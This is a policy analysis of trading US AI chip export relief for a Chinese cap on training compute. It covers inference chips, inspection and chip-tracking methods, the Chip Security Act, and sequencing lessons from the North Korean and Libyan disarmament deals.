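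On these assumptions, H20s could do more than half the work of reinforcement learning, and faster than H100s. That is the main reason IFP called inference chips critical to developing leading models and wanted BIS to control them. Caps on links would not prevent this use, because the model's attempts are only text and could be sent over a connection of 125 kilobytes a second. A developer could generate them on many capped groups and send them to one ordinary cluster for training. The caps would cause some trouble, because reinforcement learning works best when the latest version of the model makes the attempts, and the groups could load a new version only when the fast links were on. Generating synthetic data with a finished model would avoid this problem. Scher and Thiergart accept that link caps might do little if generating such data became most of the cost of training.

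A training cap could count the operations spent generating attempts and data as part of a training run. An inspector would then have to find out whether the generated text was used for training. Measuring the chip alone would not be enough, because it does the same work whether it is answering a customer or producing an example for the next model.

Developers can also substitute inference for training. A model often does better if it works longer on a problem or makes several attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the developer used enough compute for inference afterwards. The figures are illustrative, but if they are even roughly right, selling China inference chips would weaken the training cap that the sale was meant to secure.

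### More agents and more chips free for training

The number of AI agents a country can run at once depends on its inference capacity. Suppose ten agents share each H20, using the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example. Even with its memory full, the chip could read all 96 gigabytes about 42 times a second, so each agent could write up to 42 tokens a second. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered could run 13 million such agents. The most capable models are larger, so the same chips would run fewer copies of them.

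Some of those agents could do AI research. Somala argues that more inference capacity would let a country run more automated researchers in parallel, and that a small early lead could grow as their discoveries improved the next generation. Agents also need training compute to test their ideas, so a strict training cap would slow this process without stopping it. Inference chips are therefore not a safe concession for someone who shares Amodei's worry about AI speeding up its own development.

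Rhodium Group raised the concern in 2025 that inference chips would strengthen Chinese industry. Beijing wants to use AI throughout the economy, particularly in manufacturing and logistics, but lacked enough inference capacity to do so. That shortage also makes the chips worth offering. An American negotiator who considered China's economic use of AI harmless could accept it in exchange for a training cap, but one who wanted to keep China behind in industry could not.

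It would be difficult to allow factory software while forbidding automated research. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how operators use models after training. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already use, but none was adequate against a powerful state running the models itself.

Imported inference chips would also free other chips for training. A Chinese company with 100,000 H100s might use 60,000 of them to generate text. Since an H20 does this work about 1.2 times as fast, 50,000 H20s could take it over, and the company could then train on all 100,000 H100s instead of 40,000. No feature of the H20 could prevent this, because the H20s would not be used for training. Only a limit on the company's total training would, and inspectors would have to check the chips it already owned.

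### Using inference chips in a deal

An inference-only sale could reliably limit only how much the imported chips themselves add to China's ability to train large models from scratch. To limit Chinese training in general, Washington would need a separate training cap that covered every large cluster and counted generated data. Washington could offer the sale in exchange for that cap, but the sale could not replace it.

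A stock cap would need to count more than TPP. If it weighted chips by TPP alone, 6.7 H20s would count as one H100, although together they could generate text in long conversations about eight times as fast. China could then build an enormous capacity for running agents and remain under the cap. In 2025, IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export rules, and BIS's January 2026 licensing policy for the H200 includes a limit on it. A stock cap could set one ceiling for total TPP and another for total memory bandwidth.

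Beijing allows H200 imports for training but reserves inference for Chinese chips, which is the opposite of this proposal. Inference-only chips would compete with Huawei in the part of the market that Beijing is trying to protect.

China might still want inference chips while its memory shortage lasts. Imported chips with fast memory could generate the answers, while Huawei's chips, which have slower memory, process the prompts. But the H200 is better than the H20 at both training and inference. As long as Washington is willing to license the H200 without limiting training, Beijing has little reason to accept such a limit in exchange for a less capable chip.

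## Making relief depend on monitoring

BIS already requires some checks on H200 sales. A laboratory tests each shipment, buyers screen their customers, and applicants list certain remote users. If relief depended on a compute limit, Washington would have to check both a buyer's promise about the chips, such as keeping them in a named data centre, and the Chinese government's promise about computing, such as allowing no training run above a set size. Most methods available today test only the buyer's promise.

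### From declaration to the next delivery

Suppose the United States agreed to let a Chinese company buy 50,000 H200s each quarter as long as China kept to a cap on training compute. Before each delivery, the company would declare the serial numbers and locations of its earlier chips, how it had linked them, and who was using them. It would also list its large training runs and how many operations each had used.

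Inspectors could not check every chip, so they would check a random sample. If 1% of 50,000 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. If only 50 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 to be equally confident. Fifty chips would matter little to a cap on large training runs, so the smaller sample would usually be enough.

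A missing chip is not always a breach, because hardware fails. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, the owner of 50,000 chips would replace about 225 a year and would have to account for the broken ones. The two governments should therefore agree beforehand how long a buyer has to explain a missing chip and how many unexplained absences to tolerate. Representative Bill Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version of a US bill on chip tracking called the Chip Security Act, would similarly give companies "reasonable time" to check or repair a tracking mechanism before reporting that it had failed to confirm a chip's status.

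The consequences could then depend on the finding:

- An unexplained discrepancy would delay the next delivery until the buyer resolved it.
- Refusing an inspection would count as a breach in itself. Otherwise, a violator could avoid any finding by keeping inspectors out.
- A confirmed training run above the cap would end deliveries and trigger the snapback.

The threat of stopping deliveries is strongest while most of the relief is still to come.

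### What inspectors could do within a year

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They group the methods by whether they check where chips are, who uses them, or what they are used for.

| Method | What it shows | Who performs it | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where chips are** | | | | |
| Export document checks | Whether a shipment went where the papers say | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Relatively established | Low |
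| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | BIS or auditor | Established | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Whether chips stay there | BIS or auditor | Relatively established | Medium |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Which chips staff can show on request | BIS or auditor | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random return requests | Whether the owner can produce a chosen chip quickly | BIS or auditor chooses; owner ships | Novel | High |
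| Timing of a chip's replies | Roughly where a running chip is | Chipmaker builds the system; exporter or user runs the check | Novel | High |
| **Who uses them** | | | | |
| Stricter customer checks | Who owns and controls the buyer | Exporter or auditor | Established | Medium |
| Audits of those checks | Whether the exporter did them properly | Auditor and BIS | Relatively established | Medium |
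| **What for** | | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Whether the stated purpose is plausible | Auditor | Relatively established | Low |
| Audits of compute supplied | How many operations a cloud customer could have performed | Cloud provider, then auditor or BIS | Novel | Medium |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results. "High" means smuggling brokers, companies hiding behind intermediaries and well-funded buyers linked to a state would all find a method difficult to evade.

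Inspectors on site can compare serial numbers with sales records and check that the equipment works, but they can still be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that they had deceived inspectors about where the servers were. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an auditor has to be sure that the picture is live and genuine, and AI is making that harder.

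A random return request would require the owner to send a specified chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, where a prompt return is good evidence that the chip has not gone to China. For a chip licensed to a company in Shanghai, a prompt return would show only that the company still has the chip.

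The timing method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known location sends a request to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore could rule out mainland China as the chip's location. A slow reply shows much less, because network delays are common. The method works only on chips that are running and connected, and a sophisticated operator might distort the timing. But it is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

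Customer checks would help little if the licensed buyer were Alibaba. They are useful mainly for finding restricted Chinese owners behind companies in other countries, and Alibaba's identity is already known. Comparing declared use with a customer's business might expose a small biology laboratory renting an enormous cluster, but it would not help much with Alibaba, because training large models is part of its normal business whether or not a run exceeds the cap.

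Only the audits of compute supplied measure what a training cap limits. Avellar and Grunewald designed these audits for cloud providers. A company that runs its own chips could produce similar records, but it would be reporting on itself.

Staffing is another problem. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. They propose that private auditors do much of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. Inspectors in China would also need permission to enter. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges American visits to Chinese buyers, so even the most established method of inspection depends on Beijing.

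### Methods that need longer

A full compute agreement would need more than this. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and only three include operating licences that expire.

A registry needs no new technology. It would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, ideally from the factory until disposal. Continuous inspection is also technically simple. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

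Inspectors could also audit how a data centre had used its time, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The operator would record every job, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check that the record was accurate. Ten thousand H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, the remaining 5% would allow at most about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations at normal efficiency, which would rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ operations. To rerun jobs, inspectors would need the operator's valuable code and data, so Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that both countries trust, but nobody has built one.

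Washington cannot recall delivered chips, but expiring licences would give it a way to stop them from working. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits spread across a chip would each hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop until it received a new signed licence. Ten thousand such circuits would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an H100. Under a compute deal, the licences could be renewed every quarter unless inspectors had found a breach.

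If only Washington could sign the licences, it could switch off Chinese data centres during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. Beijing might find a joint body more acceptable, but the two governments would then have to agree on what would happen if it deadlocked.

Other hardware would report what a chip has done. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power use, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. A stronger design would use a separate secure processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

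Ansari is more cautious, noting that no working prototype of on-chip metering exists. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years until enough chips have the feature. If companies started now, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, so a deal made in 2027 would have to rely on people, cameras and records.

### What monitored imports show about other chips

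Even perfect monitoring of American chips would provide no direct information about Huawei's. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose China has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the 600,000 it has just imported under a deal come with every condition described above.

| Part of China's stock | H100-equivalents | Share | What could bring it under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips bought under the deal | 600,000 | 40% | Conditions of sale |
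| Chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers | 600,000 | 40% | Declarations by factories, designers and owners |
| American chips bought legally earlier | 200,000 | 13% | Owners' declarations, compared with sellers' records |
| Smuggled chips | 100,000 | 7% | An amnesty for owners, and inspections of undeclared sites |

Inspectors who found nothing wrong could conclude that China had at least 600,000 H100-equivalents and that those chips had not taken part in a forbidden training run. They could conclude nothing about the other 60%, because anyone planning a violation would choose unmonitored chips.

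The 40% figure depends on an outside estimate of China's total. If China actually had 2 million H100-equivalents, the monitored share would be 30%, but the records from the imported chips would be the same.

The unmonitored chips would be more than enough to violate a training cap of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so roughly 32,000 of them could reach the cap in that time. China would have 28 times that many unmonitored. To rule out such a run by counting chips alone, inspectors would have to cover about 98% of the stock. Less coverage would be enough in practice, since scattered chips are hard to use together and intelligence agencies might notice a large project, but covering 40% of the stock would still be far too little.

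A stock cap would have the same problem. If the cap were 1.5 million chips, the monitored imports would account for 600,000, and someone would have to show that China had no more than 900,000 other chips. Outside estimates of Huawei's output in a single year have differed by a factor of four, so they would not be enough to prove it.

The imports could even make a violation easier, since a company could move its customers' work to the imported chips and use its other chips for prohibited training. Inspectors would then find only permitted work on the chips they checked.

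Nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake. In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, as Avellar and Grunewald recount. It later began to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole, using many kinds of information.

### Closing the gap

Washington could first widen the conditions of sale by requiring each approved company to declare all its AI chips, whoever made them, and admit inspectors to every data centre that held them. If the ten companies cleared to buy H200s owned 600,000 of the 900,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents, coverage would rise from 40% to 80%. The remaining 300,000 would still be enough for nine simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The conditions would not apply to companies that bought no American chips, including any working secretly for the state.

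Covering the remainder would require the Chinese government to declare the country's AI chips and data centres when the deal began, including smuggled hardware and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It would then report production, imports and disposals, so that inspectors could check whether each quarter's closing stock equalled its opening stock plus new chips, minus those scrapped or exported.

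To check domestic production, inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories, to memory makers such as CXMT, and to the companies that package Huawei's processors. If inspectors counted only silicon wafers, a factory could report that 35% of its dies worked when the true figure was 45%, and make 29% more working dies than they expected. Inspectors would have to compare wafer counts with memory deliveries and finished processors, because falsifying all three consistently would be harder.

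Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that monitors could track new chips because so few companies make the most advanced ones. But the companies they have in mind, such as TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML, are all outside China. Their plan would halt production at any factory that monitors could not track. Applying that rule to SMIC would demand much more of China than a limit on training would.

The form of relief could make monitoring slightly easier. If the United States let Huawei buy HBM instead of letting China buy finished chips, the suppliers would know how many stacks they had delivered, and inspectors could calculate how many processors that memory could complete. Inspectors would still need other evidence about processors built with Chinese memory.

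Hidden chips are the hardest part of monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, and another 1.12 million to China but not to particular owners. Knowing a chip's owner does not always reveal its location, since the facilities Epoch had identified held only 15% of the chips.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, but less than three days to perform 10²⁴, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. Satellites would therefore be much better at checking a high cap than a low one. The deal would also need to give inspectors the right to visit suspicious sites that China had not declared, and to protect Chinese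 engineers who reported violations.

Washington can offer chip sales in exchange for this access, but the sales alone do not provide it. China would be opening its chip factories and private data centres to foreigners, and might consider that a bigger concession than the compute limit. If the limit applied to both countries, China would ask to see American facilities too.

### Tracking as a back door

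In July 2025 the White House recommended verifying the location of advanced AI chips. Late that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 and asked about "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown", McCarthy and Mattingly report in *Nvidia and AMD will give US 15% of China sales*. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster claimed that the H20 might contain back doors and pointed out that Chinese customers could choose not to buy it. In its denial, Nvidia wrote that back doors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

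Nobody has published evidence that the H20 had such a feature. But China's complaint is reasonable as an objection to future chips. A tracking system sends information to a server that an American company may control, and the software updates that maintain it could change what the chip does. An expiring licence goes further because it is designed to let someone outside China stop the chip. The US government has made much the same complaint about Huawei's telecoms equipment.

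Careful design would answer some of this. Chinese engineers could examine the tracking software, the two countries could run the timing servers together, and the secure processor could use an open design, as some of its proponents recommend. On-site audits need no device on the chip, but they bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Beijing could reasonably refuse either devices or inspectors, but if it refused both, it could not offer Washington a verifiable limit.

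Tracking gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. If they replaced 100,000 of the monitored imports in the example with Huawei chips of equal power, the monitored share would fall from 40% to 33%.

### The Chip Security Act

American legislators are considering chip tracking for a different purpose, to stop smuggling. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026. Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June.

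Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. It could accept any of several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, assurances from an American company that keeps control of the chips, and timing checks. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and user. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware, or a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area. If the requirements put American companies at an undue disadvantage, officials could waive them.

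The bill would be of limited use for a compute deal. The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A chip that Washington has licensed to a Chinese company is in China legally, and the bill does not require the mechanism to report how the company uses it. The optional record would be more useful, as the start of a registry, but it would leave out Huawei's chips and chips in the United States.

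The bill does link monitoring to relief in one respect, by requiring the Commerce Department to report any recommendations for more flexible export controls on chips that carry security mechanisms. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggested that better detection of smuggling could bring "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners. Its sponsors were evidently not thinking of China, but export relief for China would rest on the same principle.

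In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a critic with no legal background, objects that the March version of the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits and extends the main deadline from 180 days to a year. Improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after passage. The timing of audits matters for any agreement because a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. Commerce could fix this in the regulations, since "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits.

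The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before each chip could connect, which would be much closer to the remote control that China fears.

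By early December, the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking, was one of three chip bills that supporters wanted to add to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. His support improves the Act's chances, but Congress has not yet passed it.

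### Rented compute as monitored relief

Cloud providers' billing records already supply much of the monitoring that would be a new burden for a chip buyer, and Ansari classes these records as usable now. A provider can also cut off a customer that breaks the terms without entering a Chinese data centre or building an off switch into the chip.

An auditor can calculate a customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the time in use and the share of top speed achieved. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed for 30 days perform about 10²⁵ operations. If the provider cannot measure that share, the auditor can assume top speed, which gives an upper bound of 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

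Avellar and Grunewald would have providers report twice a year. That is too slow for a training cap, since the same customer could perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations between reports. Ansari describes a proposal for automatic warnings when a customer reaches a set fraction of a threshold. The provider would not need to read the customer's code or data. Providers would also have to share totals with one another, much as banks share signs of fraud, because a customer could rent from several at once.

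The records are better at showing how much a customer computed than what it computed. In cooperative conditions, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who were trying to disguise their work. A cautious agreement would therefore limit each customer's total operations, whatever the stated use, although this would also restrict some harmless work.

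All this depends on the provider being independent of its customers. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker that belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. In less than two years, Aivres exported more than $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where they were ultimately used for customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. A data centre may therefore not be a neutral monitor even if it is outside China. Washington would have more reason to trust records from an American cloud company, or from a foreign one that allowed independent audits.

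The legal basis for these conditions is incomplete. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access, and supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would provide it. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS can already restrict cloud access through conditions on chip exports or through its rules for American citizens and companies. The November rule also works through the supply of chips. BIS could therefore make reporting and customer limits a condition of new hardware licences, but a statute would let it regulate cloud rentals directly.

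Renting helps monitors track American chips but not Chinese ones. If China rented the 600,000 H100-equivalents in the example instead of importing them, Washington could measure and stop their use, but the other 900,000 would be no easier to monitor. Without wider access to China, monitors could use rental records to verify only a cap on training with rented chips. Chinese companies could still train larger models at home, as far as Huawei's chips allowed.

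## The order of steps: lessons from North Korea and Libya

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a compute limit, how to verify it and what export relief to grant, one of them would have to act first. If the United States delivered the chips first, China could keep them and ignore the limit. If China opened its data centres first, the United States could study them and withhold the chips.

### Why instalments help

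Governments usually deal with this by dividing the exchange into small steps. Suppose there are ten steps, and in each one, each side gives up something worth 6 to itself and 10 to the other, so each gains 4. A government that takes the other's concession and withholds its own keeps the 6. The other side then stops making concessions, and the government that cheated loses the 4 it would have gained from every later step. Cheating at the first step therefore saves 6 and forfeits 36, while cheating at the tenth forfeits nothing. If both sides expect cheating at the tenth step, they have no future gains to lose by cheating at the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Having no fixed last step avoids this, because each side always has future gains to lose.

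A step-by-step exchange needs concessions that can be divided and, ideally, taken back. A reactor is hard to hand over in stages because it generates no electricity until it is complete, and factory inspections can't be undone because the inspectors keep what they learned.

North Korea and Libya both traded weapons programmes for relief, but the steps came in very different orders. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in 1994 and kept them intact while it waited for a large reward at the end. Libya handed over most of its nuclear equipment within months and received its rewards afterwards.

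### The Agreed Framework, clause by clause

In 1992 North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium to the IAEA, but inspectors concluded that it had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, and by the spring of 1994 the dispute threatened to become a war. American and North Korean delegations then met in Geneva from 23 September to 21 October and signed a deal on the last day, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreed Framework* (1994).

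| Commitment | When due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes three plants and stops building two reactors | Within a month | Inspectors confirmed the freeze in late November 1994 |
| Both sides reduce barriers to trade | Within three months | Broad US easing came only in June 2000 |
| The US side agrees terms for supplying two light-water reactors | Best efforts within six months | December 1995 |
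| North Korea readmits inspectors to sites outside the freeze | Once the supply terms are agreed | March 1996 |
| The US side supplies 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year | Until the first new reactor is finished | Often late; stopped after November 2002 |
| North Korea accounts for its past plutonium | After much of the reactor project is built, before key nuclear parts arrive | Never reached |
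| North Korea sends its spent fuel abroad | As those parts arrive | In containers by April 2000, but never left |
| The US side finishes the first reactor | Target of 2003 | First concrete in August 2002; cancelled in May 2006 |
| North Korea dismantles its old plants | Before the second new reactor is finished | Never reached |

Light-water reactors produce waste that is harder to turn into weapons, and North Korea could not make their fuel itself. The oil replaced the energy North Korea gave up by shutting its own reactors.

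The key parts were the main safeguard for the United States. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the congressional audit agency, describes how American officials calculated what North Korea would gain by breaking the deal at different points. If it broke the deal early, it would have some oil and help with storing its spent fuel. If it later refused to account for its plutonium, it would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors, and the United States would have had the plutonium plants idle for several years.

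North Korea protected itself in a similar way. It kept its plants and regularly ran some of the plutonium-separation equipment so that it would still work if the deal collapsed. It also refused to settle the questions about its past until the reactors were well advanced. American officials told GAO that North Korea saw this delay as leverage to make Washington keep its promises.

### Late oil and later reactors

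The United States had trouble meeting its first obligations. President Clinton had promised North Korea's leader that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil (Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*). Less than three weeks later, Republicans, who largely opposed the deal, won both houses of Congress.

*KEDO* (Aoki, 2017), a history of the international consortium that Washington set up to carry out the deal, describes how the money ran short. The secretary of state expected the arrangement to cost the United States $20 million to $30 million a year. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2009) reports that American contributions rose from $9.5 million in 1995 to $90.5 million in 2002. The Arms Control Association reported that the oil quota for the year ending in October 1997 arrived in December, although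 North Korea may have caused part of that delay. At a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing, a senator said that KEDO was $47 million in debt and had delivered only 152,000 of that year's 500,000 tons of oil. North Korea had responded by starting maintenance on its plutonium plant, a warning it could easily reverse.

Deliveries then improved, and Jones (1999) told Congress in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that they had reached a total of 1.9 million tons by July 1999. The reactors fell much further behind. South Korea had agreed to pay 70% of the estimated $4.6 billion and Japan about $1 billion, but the supply agreement alone came nine months late by Aoki's count, and KEDO had to build a port, roads and housing before it could start on the reactors. By June 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) did not expect them to be finished until well after 2010. Even then, North Korea's grid could not have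 handled the output of one reactor. Upgrading it would have cost more than $1 billion, which no KEDO member wanted to pay.

The largest reward was therefore moving further away while North Korea was supposed to be waiting for it. A distant reward gives a country a reason to keep its promises only if the country expects to receive it.

### What inspectors could and could not see

Inspectors used seals, cameras and visits at as little as 20 minutes' notice, and were confident that the five frozen sites had stopped work. But North Korea would not let them install instruments on its tanks of liquid nuclear waste, which held evidence of how much plutonium it had made. It also never satisfied them about how many components it had built for the two unfinished reactors.

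Postponing the accounting damaged the evidence. Some of the radioactive substances that could reveal a reactor's history decay within years, and from 1995 the IAEA repeatedly warned that it might lose any chance of checking North Korea's 1992 declaration. North Korea replied that the deal did not yet require it to cooperate on this. It was right about the timing, and American negotiators had accepted the delay because North Korea would not sign without it.

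A compute deal could repeat this mistake. Companies delete training logs, replace chips and move servers, so a government that agreed to declare its past training runs three years into the deal might have little evidence left by then. Preserving the records should be one of the first obligations, even if inspectors do not read them until later.

### The enrichment dispute

In early October 2002, an American delegation confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The Americans said a senior North Korean official admitted it. North Korea denied the admission but later acknowledged the programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

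The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment. However, *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) explains that the framework required North Korea to stay in the NPT and take steps to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. The American accusation was therefore well founded, although inspectors had no right to search for such a plant until the reactor project was further along. North Korea answered that Washington had already broken the deal through construction delays, sanctions and threats of attack.

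In November 2002, KEDO decided to stop the oil shipments. On 12 December, North Korea said it would restart its frozen nuclear plants. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003 and cancelled them in 2006.

The order of steps had partly worked. North Korea had received no key nuclear parts, and the United States had spent about $400 million over eight years in which North Korea made no new plutonium. A former American ambassador to South Korea estimated that North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. That is a high estimate from a supporter of engagement, but the three reactors would certainly have produced a great deal of plutonium.

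The response to the violation was less successful. US intelligence thought in November 2002 that the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The spent fuel under IAEA seal could yield plutonium for about six weapons in six months. When Washington and its partners stopped the oil to punish the secret enrichment programme, they lost the freeze on the faster plutonium programme. Officials who opposed the deal were willing to accept that. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for".

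Even if continuing all the shipments would have rewarded cheating, as defenders of the decision can argue, there were responses short of ending them, such as withholding one shipment while keeping the inspectors in place. A compute deal would need similar responses, so that finding one hidden cluster did not release China from the cap everywhere else.

### "Action for action"

The phrase "action for action" comes from a joint statement that six governments (the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas) adopted in September 2005, not from the Agreed Framework. In the statement, reproduced as *Six-Party Talks, Beijing, China* (2005), North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the others committed to taking "coordinated steps" in line with "commitment for commitment, action for action".

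The 1994 deal specified actions and tied several of them to stages in building a reactor. The 2005 statement set out a principle, left the actions to be agreed later, and postponed even discussing a reactor until "an appropriate time". North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, before the parties had agreed on a first step.

In February 2007 the six governments agreed on a phased plan, set out in the Nautilus Institute's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007). Within 60 days, North Korea would shut its main nuclear site at Yongbyon and readmit inspectors, while the others began shipping 50,000 tons of oil. In the next phase, North Korea would declare all its nuclear programmes and disable its plants so that they would be slow to restart. Aid across both phases would total the equivalent of one million tons of oil, so the first instalment was 5% of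 the whole, and each side could see whether the other had delivered.

Even the first oil came late, in July. In June 2008 North Korea complained that it had completed 80% of the disablement steps but received only 36% of the aid, and it slowed the removal of fuel rods from its reactor. The comparison overstated the imbalance, because the aid was also for a full declaration, but the parties had not agreed how many tons of aid each disablement step was worth. Japan gave nothing because of an unrelated dispute over Japanese citizens North Korea had abducted.

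The final quarrel was over verification. In October 2008 Washington took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism after reaching what it believed was an informal agreement on how to verify the declaration. A month later North Korea denied agreeing to the measures. Manyin and Nikitin report that the State Department then said oil shipments would stop, while Russia and China continued to link aid to disablement alone. By March 2009 the four contributing governments had delivered 690,000 tons of oil or its equivalent. In April the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors again.

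Small steps limited what each side lost, and they let North Korea respond to a late shipment by slowing its work instead of leaving the deal. But the deal did not specify what would be given in return for each act or how the act would be checked, and small steps could not make up for that.

### Libya gives up its equipment first

In early March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan intelligence officers approached their British counterparts and offered to discuss ending Libya's weapons programmes. The talks stayed secret for nine months. According to a former US official cited in the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*, Washington offered to lift its sanctions if Libya verifiably dismantled the programmes. Historians and officials disagree about whether the invasion or years of sanctions and diplomacy did more to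 persuade Libya to disarm.

Libya announced its decision on 19 December. American and British teams arrived on 18 January 2004, and nine days later a flight carried about 55,000 pounds of documents and equipment, including two complete advanced centrifuges, to the United States. The energy secretary said in March that this was only 5% of what the United States would eventually remove.

American relief followed in stages:

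- On 26 February 2004, Washington lifted its travel ban and let companies begin negotiations in Libya.
- On 23 April it permitted most trade, and in June it opened a liaison office in Tripoli.
- On 20 September it ended most of the remaining sanctions and released frozen Libyan assets.
- In May 2006 it announced Libya's removal from the list of state sponsors of terrorism and restored full diplomatic relations.

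Libya had received most of the economic relief within nine months of its announcement, but its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, still complained. In late 2004 he told a French newspaper that other countries would not follow Libya's example if it went unrewarded (Los Angeles Times, *Libya Says Compliance Rewards Have Been Few*). Two months later he said, "They promised, but we haven't seen anything yet," and suggested something like the Marshall Plan (Dawn, *Qadhafi not happy with US, UK on WMDs*, 2005). In 2009 Libya's UN ambassador said that the country had received "nothing" and that North Korea and Iran were hesitating as a result (UPI, *Libya losing patience with United States*, 2009).

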